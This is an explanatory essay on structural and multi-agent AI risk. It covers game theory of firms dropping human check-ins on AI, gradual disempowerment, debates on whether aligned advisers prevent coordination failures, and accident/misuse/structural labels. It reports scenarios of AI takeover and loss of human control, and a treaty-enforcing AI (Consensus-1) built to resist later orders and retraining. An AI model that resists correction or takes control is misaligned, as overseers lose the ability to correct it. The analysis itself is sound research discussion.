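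A penalty greater than 1 for dropping check-ins reverses the choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that drops them gets 2.5 if its rival keeps them, compared with 3 for keeping them. If its rival drops them, it gets 0.5 for dropping them and 1 for keeping them. Keeping check-ins is now the dominant choice, so a loyal adviser will recommend it. Both firms end up with 3, nobody pays the penalty, and both boards would have voted for the penalty beforehand. The penalty only has to exceed a firm's private gain from dropping check-ins, so it can be much smaller than the damage it prevents. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine must be greater than 4 for the expected penalty to exceed 1.

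Repeated dealings can take the place of a fine. Suppose each firm keeps its check-ins until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A firm that drops first gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. Keeping the check-ins is worthwhile as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. This deterrent fails if the advantage from a single round is enough to drive the rival out of business.

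The boards could also escape this dilemma by caring about each other. If each board gave its rival's payoff more than half the weight it gave its own, keeping check-ins would be the better choice whatever the rival did. An intent-aligned AI system would then recommend keeping them, because it adopts its principal's priorities, whether narrow or generous.

### When dropping check-ins would be fatal

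Two points each is a disappointing result but not a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both firms get −100 if they both drop their check-ins, and the other payoffs stay the same. Dropping is still better if the rival keeps its check-ins, because 4 is more than 3. But if the rival drops them, keeping gives 1 and dropping gives −100, so neither choice is dominant any more. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

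Chicken has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one firm drops its check-ins while the other keeps them. The firm that keeps them does worse than its rival, but it would do even worse if it dropped them too. Neither outcome is a coordination failure, because the firm that drops its check-ins gets 4 and would get only 3 if both firms kept them.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Let *q* be the probability that the rival drops its check-ins. A firm that keeps its own has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*. A firm that drops them has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 4 − 104*q*. These are equal when *q* = 1/102, so each firm drops its check-ins slightly less than 1% of the time. If the firms choose independently, both drop them about once in 10,000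 decisions. Firms that faced the choice 1,000 times, deciding independently each time, would have about a 9% chance of both dropping them at least once.

A worse catastrophe makes the firms more careful. If each would get −1,000 when both drop their check-ins, each drops them with probability 1/1,002. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain two firms that see the danger, even without a treaty or a regulator. But a board that underestimates the danger and believes the joint outcome is still 2 will drop the check-ins, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

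The restraint also depends on each firm's choice being decisive. In the two-player game, if the rival drops its check-ins, a firm knows that its own choice will determine whether the catastrophe happens. With a thousand firms, one firm's choice rarely determines this. Suppose catastrophe follows if at least 500 firms drop their check-ins. One firm's choice is then decisive only if exactly 499 others drop theirs. If the firm considers every number of others from 0 to 999 equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000. Its expected loss from dropping is about 0.1 points (a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling 101 points, from 1 to −100). Its expected gain is about 0.5 points, because it gains 1 point in the roughly half of cases where fewer than 499 others drop. So it drops its check-ins, and other firms that reason the same way do too.

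A firm that considered the catastrophe ten times worse would hold back under the same assumptions. But the assumption that every number is equally likely makes the firm's choice unusually important. If the firm thinks each of the others has a 60% chance of dropping, the chance that exactly 499 drop is less than one in a billion, so even a very large loss might not deter it.

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* examines a similar problem in climate policy. It describes how a known danger threshold, such as 2°C of warming, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation serves each country's own interest. This works for large emitters such as China and the United States because the world can't stay below the threshold without them, so each has a selfish reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will too. If nobody knows where the threshold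 is, the prisoner's dilemma returns.

Experiments support this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a study by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten people contributed poker chips to prevent a loss of €15 per person. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 80% of groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the number was between 140 and 160, no group did. With a narrower range of 145 to 155, 40% did. Each condition had ten groups and the stakes were small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the drop from eight successful groups to none is large.

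The players in that study made a single decision, whereas Hurlstone and colleagues ran a game of ten rounds, in which groups of six began with a very uncertain threshold and some received a warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the threshold to within 10% led people to contribute more and made catastrophe less frequent, although not reliably. A warning that narrowed it only to within 30% did not have this effect. AI companies know even less than these players, because nobody knows how many companies can stop supervising their systems before people lose control. A few dominant companies might still restrain themselves if each knew that its own decision could be fatal. In a crowded industry with an unknown threshold, a penalty or an agreement would have to provide the restraint that fear provides in the two-firm game.

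### Whether competition must eliminate human values

Even if every board drops its check-ins, human values will disappear from the economy only if competition puts people who hold them at a disadvantage. Critch argued that it would. He expected that companies using their resources only to acquire more would beat companies that cared about, for example, humans having good relationships with their children. If he is right, anyone who spends money on human welfare will eventually own almost nothing.

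Christiano's comparison of an owner who saves 95% with an economy that saves 99% suggests that this would happen slowly. The comparison extends to other savings rates if everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the wealth of an owner who saves a fraction *s* has grown by a factor of 10,000 to the power of *s*/0.99. Dividing that factor by 10,000 gives the proportion of their initial share that they keep.

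| Fraction of income saved | Growth of the owner's wealth | Proportion of initial share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | about 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 75% | about 1,100-fold | 11% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |

An owner who saves about 91.5% of their income loses half their share, and one who saves only half their income keeps about 1%. The argument therefore fails if preserving human values takes a large part of everyone's income throughout the period of growth.

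Christiano thought the cost would be low because keeping people safe at their present standard of living takes a roughly fixed amount of money, which becomes a smaller share of income as income grows. A family that spends half its income on living costs would need only 5% of it if its income rose tenfold. Even the owner who saves half throughout ends up about 105 times richer than at the start. That owner loses influence but can still live comfortably, provided that others respect their property.

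The cost might rise if machines and people need the same land and water, which is how humans die out in the Production Web. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell estimates that about 5% of world income goes to owners of natural resources. He expects this share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Food might then be expensive even for people who were once rich.

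Christiano also relied on a thought experiment about two civilizations that settle space. One wants to create happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can copy its rival's methods until there is nothing left to settle, and then use its resources for happiness. Instructions for this later switch would add almost nothing to the weight of a spacecraft, so the first civilization could expand almost as fast as the second. The example shows that a group with humane goals can compete as hard as a group without them if it is willing to wait. It is less helpful for the first years of an automated economy, because people need food and air while the competition is still going on.

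Critch worried that companies indifferent to people would pull ahead early in a fast transition. Speed alone doesn't produce this result, because in the savings calculation an owner's final share depends on how much the economy grows, not on how many years the growth takes. A fast transition gives governments less time to react, but the power-seekers still need some advantage other than saving a little more.

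A higher rate of return would be such an advantage, and it can have a much greater effect than saving. If the owner who saves 95% also earns a return 10% lower than everyone else's, they keep about 28% of their initial share instead of 69%. With a return 20% lower, they keep about 12%. Check-ins could easily lower returns in this way, because their main drawback is that they slow a company down. Critch said that advantages too small to attract a regulator's attention could become large as they accumulated, and these figures support his claim. But he did not show that caring about people lowers returns by anything like 10%. The gap would also close if a company found a faster way to supervise its systems.

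Trammell gives other reasons to doubt that everyone will earn the same return. Rich investors already do better than poor ones, partly because they can buy into fast-growing private companies before the public can. In the past, the accumulation of capital tended to correct the resulting inequality. Extra machines were less useful without more workers to operate them, so returns fell and wages rose. Trammell expects this to stop once machines can replace workers completely. Almost everything would then eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the transition and saved the most afterwards. People without capital would have no wages to save from, so even a very high savings rate would not help them.

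Taxes could correct much of this, since Christiano pointed out that they usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example would require. Countries with low taxes might grow faster and attract more business, but he thought they would win even more slowly than the high savers. He considered war and insecure property a greater danger. Trammell gives a reason to expect faster tax competition. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade at a return of 5% a year, but after only one year at 100%, which might be possible in a fully automated economy.

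A government that taxes capital heavily would then lose most of it within a few years, and a government that undercuts its neighbours would gain the capital they lost. If all of them cut their taxes, none attracts extra capital and all have less money to support people who can no longer earn wages. Today a group of countries can punish a tax haven without losing much, because a haven's economy is usually small. Trammell warns that in an automated world the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and could threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

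## Whether aligned AI advisers would prevent coordination failures

Governments that keep undercutting each other's taxes might each have an AI adviser that could warn them where this leads. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2021 comment on Critch's Production Web post that such warnings would prevent most catastrophes of this kind. He agreed with Kosoy and Christiano that the post's stories could hardly happen if single-single alignment worked well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar argument in 2025 about gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without a coordinated seizure of power.

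### The argument

Neither man set the argument out as a list, but it has five premises.

1. AI advisers that are aligned with their principals will forecast the catastrophe truthfully. Shulman and Greenblatt both rely on this.
2. Leaders will listen, and they do not want the catastrophe. Shulman stresses that they would die with everyone else, and Greenblatt that they would lose their own power.
3. The actors with the power to stop the catastrophe are few enough to negotiate. Shulman holds this, but Greenblatt's version does not need it.
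4. Those actors can strike a bargain and enforce it. Shulman holds this, and Kosoy supports it by arguing that AI systems have reason to become cooperative. Greenblatt expects some coordination but thinks that some people would keep power without it.
5. Leaders can still take back what they have delegated to AI. Shulman finds irreversible delegation to incompetent systems implausible, and Greenblatt expects people to keep explicit control of almost all organizations.

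If all five premises are true, well-advised leaders will see a catastrophe coming and prevent it. Shulman claimed only that reasonably good single-single alignment would remove a large majority of the risk. That limit is sensible because small doubts about each premise add up. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

Shulman thought there were few powerful actors because wealth is concentrated. He put the economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. These two blocs therefore had about 40% of world output, and he thought AI and computing were even more concentrated. Such powers already regulate companies, and they have invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. They could also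 stay ahead of smaller rivals while accepting a large alignment tax, which is the speed, cost or capability an actor gives up by using a better-aligned system. Within each country, AI advisers would help officials detect and suppress any company that tried to overthrow the government.

The argument applies only once single-single alignment works. Shulman thought competition was the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He therefore considered it more important for humans to coordinate while developing AI than for the finished systems to coordinate with each other.

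### Loyal advisers with poor judgement

Another participant in the thread rewrote the Flash War so that no AI system betrays its principal and no leader knowingly takes a huge risk. Two governments hand most military decisions to AI systems, mistakenly believing the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems commit to hair-trigger retaliation. They tell their principals this and sincerely persuade them that the strategy is the best available and won't end in catastrophe. Something then triggers the retaliation. The fighting moves too fast for people to intervene, or leaders decide their best chance is to keep trusting the machines. Neither side can tell how determined the other is, so the systems fight on until humanity is extinct or civilization cannot recover.

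These systems could all be aligned in Christiano's sense, since an aligned assistant can still be wrong. Shulman replied that leaders were unlikely to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI trusted to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting nuclear war. Its forecasts should be calibrated, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

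The other participant was less confident. Leaders who had seen AI outperform people in many fields might assume it would do the same in war, and competition might shorten the testing that would have shown they were wrong. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even leaders who could take back control during a war might not dare to, because pausing could mean defeat.

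Shulman's reply works well for the superintelligent advisers he had in mind, but less well for systems with uneven abilities, which might command an army very well and still misjudge how an enemy would respond to a threat. An adviser's calibration about nuclear crises is also hard to test, because nobody can run hundreds of real ones and count how many end in war.

An accurate forecast may not deter governments from risking a catastrophe. Suppose advisers to two rival governments correctly put the risk of catastrophe at 2% a year, and both governments accept it every year because they would otherwise fall behind. The chance of a catastrophe within 30 years is about 45%. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

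### Whether leaders would act on a warning

Climate change is a reason to doubt that leaders act on good advice. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares the reports of the UN's climate panel to an oracle's advice. The reports describe the consequences of climate change in detail and with broad scientific agreement, but governments still do too little. Short-term interests can capture political systems, and AI could make this worse by giving those interests better tools to influence public opinion.

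Shulman had anticipated the comparison. He thought leaders facing their own imminent deaths would behave more as they have with nuclear weapons than as they have with climate change, where much of the harm falls on other people and later generations. Another commenter added that the many nuclear near misses might be mildly reassuring, because they suggest that something strong keeps stopping governments before the worst outcome. But the number of near misses is weak evidence, because people could not have survived to count them if one had ended in full-scale war.

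The comparison with nuclear weapons works best when the danger is sudden and obvious. But in Critch's example of two rival cultures, a power-seeking subculture grows inside one of them so subtly that the leaders never meet to regulate it. He offered this as an alternative to Shulman's account, in which leaders act together against a loss of control.

If the subculture's companies grow 1% a month faster than the rest of the economy, one month's difference will not cause alarm, but after ten years their size relative to the rest of the economy will have grown 3.3-fold. A competent adviser could calculate this at the start, so Critch's example requires leaders who never ask for the calculation, or who dislike the answer and carry on. They might well carry on, since their country gains on its rival for as long as the subculture is growing.

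Shulman's optimism led Critch to put numbers on his own view. He gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each keep reducing control over their technology and making its economic activity less safe until humanity went extinct against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because AI researchers had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were putting pressure on the industry. These were his personal betting odds in 2021, not estimates derived from a model.

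The estimates also don't show how much alignment would help. Shulman agreed that a rebellion involving software from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility, but he expected it to come from poorly aligned systems, perhaps because one party had gained an advantage by refusing to take on the alignment tax. Someone could therefore accept Critch's 10% and still think better single-single alignment would eliminate most of that risk.

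### How people might lose influence gradually

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of control in more detail. It starts by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people control them directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government with no willing soldiers or officials can't govern.

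AI weakens both kinds of influence. In the economy, it replaces workers and then the people who decide what companies do, so consumers have less to spend and employees have less power to object. In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, a state run largely by AI could become more efficient while leaving its citizens fewer ways to take part. Losses of influence in one area can also worsen losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing public opinion, and voters may then elect a government that protects people less.

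Rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil, illustrate the political danger. A government that depends on taxes from wages loses revenue when its citizens strike or emigrate, so it has a reason to educate and listen to them. Oil revenue keeps coming in without their cooperation. Revenue from automated companies could have the same effect on many more governments, and automated police and armies could remove the need for soldiers willing to follow orders. Citizens might keep the vote, but a government that ignored the result would lose much less than it would today.

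Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough to prevent this. One of them explained in an online exchange with Greenblatt that AI is mostly developed and deployed by companies, states and other self-preserving institutions, rather than by individual people. Even if AI systems are aligned with those institutions, people may still lose influence, because the institutions serve people much less reliably than they appear to. They appear reliable now partly because they still need people.

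Critics doubt that the process would go that far. One reader on the discussion page *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims like those about rentier states. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic guesses that such a catastrophe is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This critic also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, arguing that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so an aligned AI might give people more effective control over their circumstances, and refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

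The same critic asks why society could not deal with the problems as they emerge. It could probably deal with many of them. The exception is a problem that takes away people's means of responding. For example, citizens can vote to tax automated companies while the government still depends on its citizens, but this may be much harder once it no longer does.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as spectators and include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it down. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to resist than the weavers were.

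Countries may also follow different paths. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security could help it absorb job losses, and that the Communist Party's control of China's economy allows it to restrict more tightly how companies use AI. Early choices may then be hard to reverse. American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the adoption of one standard. Jedlička therefore thinks countries are more likely to diverge than to undergo a disempowerment that is both global and permanent. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI, even before it arrives.

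These mechanisms make the future harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. Protest might force leaders to act on a warning they would otherwise ignore, but it might also fail, as machine-breaking did. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to hold back a revolt. A bad arrangement can also become as hard to reverse as a good one. Even an honest adviser's forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. Jedlička gives the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, if two governments' advisers each warn that the other government will probably race, both might start racing because of the forecast.

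### A representative for everyone

Greenblatt proposes preventing gradual disempowerment by giving people AI systems that represent their own interests. He expects leaders and shareholders to ask these systems where a proposed arrangement would lead, and to choose something else if the answer is that humans will lose all power. He finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask, or that they would put an AI in charge of their organization and align it with a mission statement instead of with themselves. He thinks voters and courts could deal with any organizations that went wrong anyway.

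In this argument, each shareholder wants to keep what they own and votes accordingly, so self-interest should leave at least some humans in control even without altruism or cooperation. Greenblatt accepted that institutions can be corrupt and wasteful, but thought these faults mostly move power between groups of people and give little of it to machines. A commenter replied that bureaucracies and automated decision systems already hold power over people.

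The author who had replied to him thought he overestimated how freely leaders act. Chief executives and prime ministers get money and status from their institutions and mostly serve those institutions in return, often without noticing. The author also doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align AI with individual people. An AI adviser might tell a citizen that only massive reform of the government could prevent disempowerment, then refuse to help because its government-aligned overseers would object.

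Another participant thought people would be too slow to stay in charge. When AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for humans to think would destroy itself. The participant imagined two teams of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its humans remain in charge. Only the more powerful team survives, and the participant predicted that Team A would win but its humans would no longer be in power.

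Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and why B's demand should put B at much of a disadvantage. If alignment is solved, B's AI can copy A's methods and let the humans decide later how to use the power, as the humane civilization does in Christiano's thought experiment about space. The humans don't slow the AI down, because it can act without waiting for their approval. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost only about 1% of today's world output, but a critic pointed out that living as comfortably as people do now costs far more.

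He then worked out what happens if alignment is not solved. Suppose only one team can win and B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. Without delays, B wins half the time. If B spends an extra month on alignment, it wins only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a 1/3 chance. If that month gives it a 50% chance of solving alignment, its chance of winning with humans still in control is 1/6, or about 17%.

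The result depends heavily on how often B must repeat this work. Suppose a second generation of AI needs another month of work, again with a 50% chance of success. B must then start more than two months ahead (probability 1/6) and succeed twice (probability 1/4), so its overall chance falls to 1/24, or about 4%. If a third generation needs another month, B has no chance. Greenblatt considered a one-time alignment tax more plausible and saw this as a central difference between his view and the other participant's.

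Even if Greenblatt is right, most people could lose their influence. He argues that some humans would probably remain in control, but he also said that a typical person should not find this reassuring. A world run by a few shareholders who keep everyone else fed would not count as complete human disempowerment, but for everyone outside that group the practical difference might be small.

Giving everyone an equally capable representative might not prevent such an outcome. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a company's AI systems share information and work towards the same goal, whereas a million people's representatives each follow a different person's instructions. The company can settle on a plan while the representatives are still negotiating, so individuals may lose power to companies even as their own assistants improve. Individuals could pool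 their representatives in something like a union, but to form one they would first have to solve the same coordination problem.

### Whether smarter parties bargain better

One of the paper's authors identified the empirical question behind much of this disagreement: whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The author leaned towards thinking that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve them.

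As a reason for optimism, Kosoy argued in the 2021 discussion that if single-single alignment works, people can ask their AI systems to design more cooperative ones. Kosoy added that an uncooperative system has an incentive to make itself cooperative if it thinks there is even a small chance its peers will do the same.

Her point holds if AI systems can see how each other will behave. In the check-in game, suppose that each firm's adviser can convert to a conditional cooperator, which recommends keeping check-ins only if the rival's adviser has also converted. If the rival's adviser has not converted, both firms drop their check-ins and get 2, as before. If it has, both firms get 3. Converting never lowers a firm's payoff and may raise it by 1, so even a very small chance that the rival has converted makes it worthwhile.

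If a rival's adviser only pretends to convert, a firm that is fooled into keeping its check-ins gets 1 instead of 2. Converting is then worthwhile only if genuine conversions are more common than convincing fakes. Systems that can inspect each other's code might be able to tell which conversions are genuine. Critch lists "open source game theory", the study of agents that can read each other's programs, among his research interests. But a company would have to reveal valuable secrets to allow this, and researchers would need to understand the code well enough to recognize a genuine conversion.

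Smarter parties can also make better threats. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each driver wants to commit first, before finding out whether the other has done the same, and if both commit, they crash. The paper's author worried that AI diplomats trying to end an arms race might enter this kind of contest. A loyal diplomat would make a binding threat if it expected the threat to help its principal. Speed and cleverness could make this worse by leaving less time to notice that the other side had already committed.

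A weaker party may instead avoid a deal because it suspects that a complicated power-sharing agreement contains something its own adviser has missed, and that it would eventually lose everything by signing. The author compared humanity's future to that of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. But these representatives spend their time defending monkeys while other humans build businesses, so they gradually become a small and powerless group. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then they run out of money paying rent.

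The author offered this as the closest simple analogy and invited people to find where it fails. One doubtful step is the fate of the investors. A monkey with a share in the whole economy gets richer as the city grows, so it goes broke only if rents rise faster than its investments, if it spends too much, or if someone takes its property. The analogy is more convincing for monkeys who own only the forest, or whose representatives serve only a few of them.

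Bargaining is more promising when few parties are involved. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises concerns about a world in which many people control superintelligent systems, but concludes that humanity could probably survive if there were only a handful, controlled by a few governments. Shulman similarly acknowledged that his argument would weaken if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the superpowers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers could stop them. Kosoy suspected that aligned AI would need a significant head start over all unaligned AI, because she doubted that safety could ever be achieved without any trade-offs. The assumption that only a few parties are involved therefore depends on how quickly the technology spreads.

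### An AI that enforces the treaty

A treaty between a few powers still needs enforcing, and the powers could build an AI to do it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, superintelligent systems in the United States and China arrange to design a new one together, Consensus-1. Its overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Neither government would have to trust the other's promises, because neither could change the AI afterwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the forecast as a prediction and said explicitly that they were not recommending it.

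The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the systems that design it are aligned. In the original scenario, the American system is aligned but the Chinese one is not. In a later variant, the systems on both sides advise their governments to build Consensus-1 together, and humanity flourishes because the new AI takes account of both governments' aims. A misaligned designer could make a treaty that protects its own interests. A commenter on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a related scenario, describes a Consensus-1 that prevents a war between two rival AI systems by limiting one to 25% of the resources in space and the other to 50%. Humans would get only the remaining quarter, which they would divide through markets and legal rights enforced by robotic police.

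Other countries would also need a reason to trust the enforcer. One reader of that scenario asked why they would sign the deal without one, particularly if nobody had told them that Consensus-1 existed. Even a country that knew about Consensus-1 would need to verify that it would enforce the published treaty and nothing else. Verifying this is an alignment problem, and the two sides would have to agree on the answer.

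Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a treaty, in *Introducing Plan A*, under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both countries could audit. Each side should benefit from the deal even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, so there are relatively few places to watch. China would also gain from an enforced tie as long as it was behind in the race.

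In the scenario built around this plan, the two countries ban runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a decade of work on alignment in which people spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Despite the slowdown, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, so governments would face the dangers of a rentier state even while the treaty held.

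Officials who discovered a flaw in the chip agreement could renegotiate it, though a government that wanted to cheat could also withdraw. Consensus-1 would prevent a government from withdrawing, but because it resists new orders, it would also prevent both governments from correcting a badly written treaty.

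## Structural risk, and whether the three labels exclude one another

Researchers who call a risk structural think it comes from the incentives and relations among actors, so they usually have in mind remedies that change those incentives or relations. For example, an enforceable treaty changes what two governments can gain by racing, whatever goals their AI systems have. The term "structural risk" grew out of dissatisfaction with two older labels, accident and misuse.

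### Beyond accidents and misuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when developers specify the wrong objective. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, usually out of malice, for example by making fake videos for political ends. By the end of the decade, most discussions of AI risk divided harms into accidents and misuse.

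Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves too much out. People who think in these terms tend to look only at the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system goes wrong. But a technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Nobody misused Europe's railways before the First World War, and the trains ran as intended. Yet on one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, the railways contributed to the outbreak of the war because their interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all.

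A government might try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and a company might try to prevent accidents by making its engineers more careful. Both measures change a single agent, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations this would not change the level of risk much. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

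They thought the influence ran in both directions. AI can change the structure, for example by helping a state find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival might then attack early in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to strike back. AI would have made war more likely even if none of the weapons used it.

Structure can also affect how people build AI, as in a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

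Within a few years the third label was familiar enough for *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) to list accident, misuse and structural risks together as risks that organizations need to manage. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in earlier publications, gives some idea of how many risks fall outside the two older labels. In 18% of its entries, a human deliberately causes harm after a system has gone into use, as in a standard case of misuse. In another 14%, an AI system unintentionally causes harm after going into use, as in a standard accident. The remaining entries, about two-thirds of the total, are not all structural. The database attributes 20% of risks to neither humans nor AI, and some of these may be in that category only because the original publication was vague about the cause.

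### A perspective or a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective, but other writers began to treat structural risks as a separate class. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tried to clear up the resulting confusion in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They thought it made no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because one can look for structural causes in any risk. They thought it better to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing those incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They agreed that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but said its boundaries would be vague.

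Clarke and Whittlestone include Christiano's *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* among their examples of AI risks with structural causes. In that story, competent people without bad intentions hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls the same events an alignment failure in his title. The two descriptions are compatible, since Clarke and Whittlestone explain why people deployed the systems, while Christiano describes what the systems then tried to do.

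In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) also treats misuse and system failures as the more immediate dangers that structural risk produces. Kilian divides structural risk into structural causes, system causes and harmful feedback loops. Competition in the Production Web is such a feedback loop, because each company that automates increases the pressure on the others to do the same.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, turned the perspective into something closer to a category. It divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, where changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Dafoe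 is a co-author, and the definition makes his earlier assumption about changing one agent a criterion.

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the countermeasures needed, and left structural risks out of their technical plan because these often require new norms or institutions. They said their four areas can overlap and do not cover everything. But they defined misalignment narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They would therefore count most failures of multi/multi delegation, Critch and Krueger's term for many people relying on many systems, as mainly structural.

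The 2025 definition has moved so far from the original idea that it does not count the Uber crash as a structural risk, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used the crash to show why structure matters. Leaving the emergency brake on would have prevented the crash, and that is a change to one system's safety controls. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in the pressure on the engineers, which could have caused another crash even if this one had not happened.

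### Whether a structural risk is anyone's fault

David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to both of the older labels. He thought that "accident" excuses developers by implying that nobody could have predicted the harm, when some of them almost certainly knew better, and that "misuse" implies a villain who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He expected instead that somewhat selfish people would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

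Several alignment researchers disagreed about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated the word with industrial disasters, in which people often fail to deal with a painfully obvious risk. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, lead author of the later DeepMind paper, made the same point about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it suggested that the problem lay in the structure and not with any particular person or organization.

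Krueger called this a good point, but still thought that structural risk was often the better description. Talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, he argued, but incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He and Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are not the only possibilities. Byrnes imagined two countries that each use an advanced AI system to win a war, and everyone dies as a result. Both systems do what their generals asked, so he would not call the outcome an accident, or necessarily call either side a bad actor.

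Who is to blame for a catastrophe is partly a separate question from what caused it. One commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested using a legal scale for blame. A person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that it might happen, fail to see a risk they should have seen, or have no reason to expect it. Only the last counts as an accident. In Critch's story of the automated chief executive, the system warned the directors before they told it to act without them, so they were probably reckless, which is the legal term for taking a known risk. But a more careful board would have fallen behind its competitors. The directors can therefore share the blame for a catastrophe that also has a structural cause.

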